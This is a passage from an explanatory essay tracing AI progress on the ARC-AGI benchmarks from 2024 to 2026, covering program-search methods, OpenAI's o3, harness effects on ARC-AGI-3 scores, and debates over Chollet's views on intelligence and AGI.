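### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

A few days after the interview, Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, described solving ARC puzzles with an ordinary LLM and no further training. He gave GPT-4o each puzzle as images and text, with worked examples of careful reasoning, and had it write about 5,000 short Python programs that might express the rule. His software ran every program on the example pairs, picked the 12 most promising failures, and prompted GPT-4o with their outputs to write about 3,000 corrected versions. It then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that got all the examples right.

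Greenblatt's method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. Without the corrections it solved 37%, and doubling the number of programs added only about three percentage points. The project took six days, and Greenblatt said in the comments on the post that it cost around $40,000. He first announced the result as a record, then qualified the claim when readers pointed out that Cole's earlier program had done about as well on the public tasks. On the semi-private tasks, a version of his method scored 43%, against 5% for GPT-4o used directly.

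Greenblatt argued that the result contradicted Chollet. He reasoned that solving half of the tasks takes at least a little learning during the test, and that choosing among a few thousand programs can't account for this learning, because thousands of random Python programs would almost never include a correct one. He concluded that GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples in its prompt. The weak point is his premise that solving half of the tasks takes learning, since brute-force search had done nearly as well without any. But that search used operations that people had designed for ARC, while GPT-4o wrote in a general-purpose language. GPT-4o also misread larger grids and often made coding mistakes, so its low score when used directly did not reflect its reasoning alone.

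Chollet welcomed the method as an example of what he had been recommending, with an LLM providing the intuition and a conventional program checking the results. He had already called the use of a code interpreter legitimate during the interview, when Patel told him about an early version of the experiment. Greenblatt's result supports Chollet's call for search, but it also counts against the strict claim that LLMs only fetch stored programs, because GPT-4o wrote correct programs for unfamiliar puzzles, although rarely. One reader suggested a clearer test, arguing that if an LLM could take the puzzles as prompts and return correct grids by itself, Chollet could no longer say that LLMs needed a separate program search.

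### OpenAI's o3

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write out a long "chain of thought" before answering. It scored 18% on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that the chains helped a model to adapt, but judged that o1 had moved only from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and was "not a departure" from fitting a curve to data. It also estimated that beating ARC with Greenblatt's kind of search would take more than 100 million programs per task.

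On 20 December OpenAI announced results for a successor, o3. Chollet described them in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize had tested the model with two computing budgets, one about 172 times as large as the other:

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
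| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | about $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

A sample is one complete attempt at a puzzle. Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that, as she understood it, o3 made the attempts independently and submitted the most common answer. Each attempt at a semi-private task used about 56,000 tokens on average. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

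The costs are estimates based on a later price of $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize lists $167 per task for the smaller budget on the public set, but at that price its count of 111 million tokens gives about $22 per task. Simon Willison (2024) recorded the original cost figure for that run as $6,677, or $17 per task, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. Paying a person to solve a task cost roughly $5.

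OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, or 300 puzzles. This broke no rule, because ARC Prize had published the tasks so that entrants could learn the format and the core knowledge. But ARC Prize did not test a version of o3 that had not trained on them, so it could not say how much of the score depended on that training. The prompt gave o3 little help. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* (2024), it only asked for the common rule that turned an input grid into an output grid.

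Even with the larger budget, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find easy. It also could not win the grand prize, because it ran on OpenAI's servers and its code was secret. OpenAI released a different version to the public in April 2025.

### What Chollet conceded

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He wrote that LLMs had long been unable to recombine their knowledge into a new program, and that OpenAI's o series had fixed this. Since the o series includes o1, this also revised the organisers' verdict of three months earlier. He denied that o3 was AGI, citing the easy tasks it failed and early signs that it might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version then in preparation. He wrote that AGI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

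OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, using a second model to evaluate which were promising, somewhat as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves. Each chain would be a program written in ordinary language. He saw two shortcomings compared with the program search he had proposed. A computer cannot run such a chain to check it, so the second model's evaluation may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. He also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled.

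Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whose *OpenAI's o3* (2024) ranked o3 alongside GPT-4 in importance, thought there might be no such search. Mitchell quotes him as saying that o1 and o3 could simply be one language model producing text in the usual way. The scores give his view some support. o3 scored 75.7% with only six attempts per puzzle, and using 172 times as much computing added 12 points, so most of its ability lay within single chains of thought. A model may still try and reject ideas within a chain, which is a kind of search, but the LLM would have learned to do that through training.

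Mitchell was impressed but uneasy. ARC had appealed to her because solvers were supposed to need little practice, few examples and little computing, but the successful systems of 2024 had used a great deal of at least one of these. She wanted to know whether o3 could apply the same ideas to variations of a task or to problems outside ARC. She recalled a program that had mastered the video game Breakout but played far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels.

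### Did he move the goalposts?

Critics accused Chollet of changing his standards. For years he had cited ARC as evidence that LLMs lacked general intelligence. When o3 passed, he called it a new kind of system, denied that it was AGI and promised a harder test.

Chollet had said much of this beforehand. He told Patel that a system that solved ARC using only core knowledge would not necessarily be AGI, though it would probably be "a huge milestone" on the way. He also told him that ARC had flaws and that a second version was coming. Even Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought people were reading too much into o3's score. Chollet had also said that adaptation to new tasks would change his mind about LLMs, and when he saw o3 adapt, he acknowledged it within the day.

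Patel had also asked whether a model that reached 80% within a year would put AI on track for AGI. Chollet said "Quite possibly, yes", as long as its developers had not trained it to anticipate the test. As far as anyone outside OpenAI could tell, o3 met that condition, since its known ARC training used only the tasks published for training. Chollet had been "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% within a year, but o3 did so in six months.

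The accusation is fairer when applied to what passing the test means. In 2020 Chollet had predicted that machines which matched humans on ARC would probably be close to the human level in fluid intelligence. In October 2024 ARC Prize's *Beat ARC-AGI* treated the fact that the test was still unbeaten as "fairly strong evidence" that AI research was missing something big, and two weeks before the o3 announcement he and his colleagues called it the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world. But in a January 2025 post, which Willison quotes, Chollet stressed how simple ARC-AGI-1 was and wrote that passing it showed only "non-zero fluid intelligence", with little indication of how close a system was to a human. Failing a very basic test can reveal a serious weakness even if passing it proves little, but this was still a clear retreat from his 2020 prediction.

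Chollet also presented o3 as proof that "architecture is everything", arguing that no amount of extra computing would have got such results from GPT-4. GPT-4o's low scores support him on scaling. But Patel's friends had relied on more than scaling. They had forecast that developers would soon teach LLMs to reason at length by rewarding correct answers, and o3 fits that forecast better than it fits Chollet's warning that this would be hard.

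## 2025 to 2026: Ndea, harder tests and what Chollet now says

Chollet left Google in late 2024. He had worked on Keras there for nine years, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. In January 2025 he and Knoop announced Ndea, a laboratory that aims to build the guided program search he had described to Patel. He explained the design in a 2025 talk, which The Decoder summarised in *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

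### Ndea's artificial programmer

Chollet distinguished two kinds of abstraction. One is recognizing that things look alike, which neural networks do well. The other is recognizing that two processes have the same structure even though they look different, as a programmer does when they see that one routine can serve in two places. He thinks networks are weak at the second kind, and gave sorting a list as an example.

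Ndea's system would combine the two. A network first extracts reusable pieces of program from large amounts of data and stores them in a library. For each new problem, the network identifies promising pieces, and a conventional search assembles them into a program. If the solution contains a useful new piece, the system adds it to the library.

He wants both the network and the library because each shrinks the search. In an invented example with 100 basic operations, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible five-step programs. If a network narrows the choice to five operations at each step, 3,125 programs remain. If the library also holds three of the five steps as a single routine, the program is only three steps long and 125 possibilities remain. The reduction depends on the network's suggestions being right, which is hardest to ensure on an unfamiliar problem.

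Such a system would improve itself in the sense Chollet accepted in 2017, since each problem it solves makes later ones easier. He hopes it will speed up science. But so far, other teams have set the records on his tests.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids but requires longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a shape stands for. People need about 300 seconds for a typical task, compared with 30 seconds on the first test. ARC Prize tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve all of them.

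AI systems scored close to zero on the new test. Chollet and his colleagues reported a score of 3% for o3, and The Decoder reported 0% for GPT-4.5, which was much larger than GPT-4 but did not reason at length. Chollet took this as further evidence that bigger models alone would not produce general intelligence. But he also described 2024 as the year when research turned to test-time adaptation, meaning any method that lets a system work out or learn something new during the test. In 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five.

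NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won that year's contest with 24.03%. It trained a small model on artificial puzzles and added test-time training. ARC Prize put the cost at about $0.20 per task. Large commercial models soon scored far higher. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

ARC Prize doubts that all of this progress reflects better adaptation. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3*, its paper on the third test, that it believed something like this had happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the digits in a puzzle to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that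 the model had seen ARC data, but not how much that raised its score.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third test, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are hidden. Each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and presses a key or clicks a cell to move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. In each game, at least two of about ten human testers finished every level at the first attempt.

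The score measures efficiency in moves, the closest that any version of ARC has come to Chollet's definition of intelligence. For each level,

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

The human figure is the number of moves made by the median player among those who finished the level, such as the third-best of five. An AI that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the human earns slightly more than full credit, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. If an AI matches the human on the first two levels of that game, takes twice as many moves on the third and then gets stuck, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%.

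The score counts only moves in the game. Between moves, a model may think for any length of time or write and run a program. The score therefore penalises blind trial and error in the game but not heavy use of computing power, which the 2019 formula also left out.

A score of 100% also requires playing better than the average human. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

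### The scores

The contest entries in this table ran offline on limited hardware and were tested on fully private tasks. The other systems ran on their developers' servers. The last column gives ARC-AGI-3 scores obtained with software adapted to one company's models.

| Test | Date | System | Score | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | |
| | 2025 contest | NVARC | 24.03% | |
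| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | |
| | 2026 contest | Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| | 2026 contest | Tufa Labs | 72.56% | |

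ARC Prize announced the contest results on 4 December. Four teams passed the 85% target on ARC-AGI-2, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

Sources disagree about Claude Fable 5.2's score. Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard set-up, while Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single score for the model, 97.72%. That is probably an adapter score, because the list's figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches Faisal's figure for that model with an adapter.

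### Why the harness matters so much

A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. ARC Prize gave every model the same simple harness, which had no tools and used a short prompt telling the model to win the game. ARC Prize reasoned that an AGI would not need special help with a new task.

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% and found two problems with the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 frames.

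OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings from its own products, one that kept Sol's reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that it avoided such settings to compare companies fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with the standard harness and with the adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and compresses long records. It published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000, and at best 62.7% with the standard harness, for $26,000. Forgetting raises the cost because a model that loses its plan makes more moves, and each move requires another request.

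Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when testers set its reasoning effort to "none". Constantin also warned against the widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and Sol's 7.8% without it.

The headline is exaggerated, though. Sol had much the same two settings in OpenAI's own experiment and reached only 38.3%, on the easier public games. Most of the improvement from there to 99.9% on hidden games must come from the newer model. The standard score is better for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter score seems more informative about whether an AI can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapter supplies memory but no hints about the games.

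A harness that people design with the games in mind, however, may help on one game and not on another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build such harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a harness lifts Sol from 13.3% to 85.1% on public games, but this is therefore weak evidence of how Sol would do on hidden ones.

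### What the winning methods show

Many of the successful systems of 2026 worked much as Chollet had been recommending since 2024. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of an LLM work separately on a puzzle, each writing and testing programs that might express the rule, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the LLM tries a few moves at a time to test its guesses, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. This version scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

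Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, took the idea further. Their harness has a model write the whole game as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plan moves inside the program before making them. The 99% is inflated because they used a second model to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better score.

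Astra did something similar without being told to. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

These results support Chollet's view that solving a new problem means building an explicit program or model and checking it against the evidence, but they count against his 2024 dismissal of LLMs as an "off-ramp". Ndea's design uses a network to guide a separate search engine, whereas in Frieder's system the LLM itself proposes the programs, reads the errors and chooses what to try next. The only conventional part is the computer that runs the code. The LLM also writes the system's reusable scripts, which resemble Ndea's library.

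An earlier result from Tufa Labs also suggests that LLMs need less special machinery than Chollet expected. Its entry, which led the ARC-AGI-3 contest at the end of June, used a small LLM that played by writing and running Python code. When ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first milestone prize, it noted the team's finding that hand-built tools made the model worse. The second- and third-place entries chose moves from pictures of the board without writing code, so code was not essential at that stage either.

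Program search without an LLM has also made progress, from a lower base. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a neural network, for a small fraction of a cent per task. Combining their program with NVARC's network raised the score on the contest leaderboard to 31.53%, more than either achieved alone, which fits Chollet's case for hybrids. The combined score is still far below what LLM agents reached in the same contest, though the combined system cost much less to run.

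Chollet can reply that none of the winners is the kind of LLM he was criticising. *ARC-AGI-3* limits the old criticism to "base LLMs", which answer without any test-time adaptation, and notes that these still do badly even on ARC-AGI-1. This claim is defensible but narrower than the one he made to Patel. The models that succeeded are LLMs with further training, as Patel's friends had predicted.

It is also unclear how far the new skill extends beyond ARC. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's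 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, answered that they don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Two games are too few to settle the question, but they show why a high score on one family of games is not enough to establish a broader gain.

### What would count as AGI now

Constantin reported that OpenAI presented Astra's 99.9% score as the start of the AGI era. ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI. In its March paper, the foundation had already described the ARC series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and humans, and said that the gap would move as AI improves.

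In the same paper, which lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, he and his colleagues argued that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and a computer can check the answers exactly, but that they still need that knowledge, whereas people can reason about subjects they know little about. They accepted that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. But they thought machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach.

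AI's work in mathematics has since tested that judgement. ARC Prize, when it announced the December results, cited AI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them. It said these proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning, memory and exploration. Mathematics meets both of the paper's conditions, because models contain a great deal of mathematical knowledge and a computer can check a proof.

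By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but it still scored 7.8% on ARC games that ordinary people finish in minutes. The harness explains part of this gap. The rest suggests that a model can be good at mathematics but bad at unfamiliar games, so a low ARC score is weak evidence about what a model can discover.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not only applying known ones. Such tasks will be harder to score than a grid or a game, because the designers must recognise new ideas that they did not write down as answers in advance.

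### Is there a ceiling on intelligence?

Chollet has also developed his 2020 remark that intelligence probably has a limit. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he objected to people who imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, which achieves little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

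The ratio in his definition compares what a system learns with the information it uses. To see where the bound comes from, suppose one of 1,024 equally likely rules is correct, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. No experiment is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining rules, so no learner can be sure of finding the correct one in fewer than ten experiments. A learner that needs eleven is already 91% as efficient as possible, and a brain a million times larger could save only one experiment.

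Towell agreed that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but called the post "mostly wrong". The bound is sound for a fixed set of problems. But the prospect of an intelligence explosion depends on how close people are to that bound, and Chollet assumes they are close when he uses the image of an almost perfect ball. Astra's results show at least that the median tester is not at the bound in these games. They can't show how much room remains, because the scoring gives almost no credit for beating the human baseline by a wide margin.

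Even with a limit on efficiency, a machine that learns no more from each experiment than a good scientist could still think faster, remember more and run as thousands of copies. Yudkowsky described this kind of gain in a 2017 thought experiment about researchers who were a thousand times faster but no cleverer. Chollet's new argument therefore makes a machine of unlimited brilliance less plausible, but the speed of AI research still depends on the bottlenecks in his older argument.

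Two reports from late 2026 bear on those bottlenecks. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that models can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. In early 2025 METR had put the doubling time at about seven months. Doubling times would shrink at the start of an intelligence explosion, but spending on AI also rose steeply over the period, and METR had moved to new tasks. The measure also tracks what the models can do, and a laboratory could build better models quickly without AI doing much of the work.

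Google DeepMind examined its own research and reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate although AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Automating one part of the work left people as the bottleneck in another, which is close to what Chollet predicted. These findings cover one company at one moment, and the company's account soon changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.
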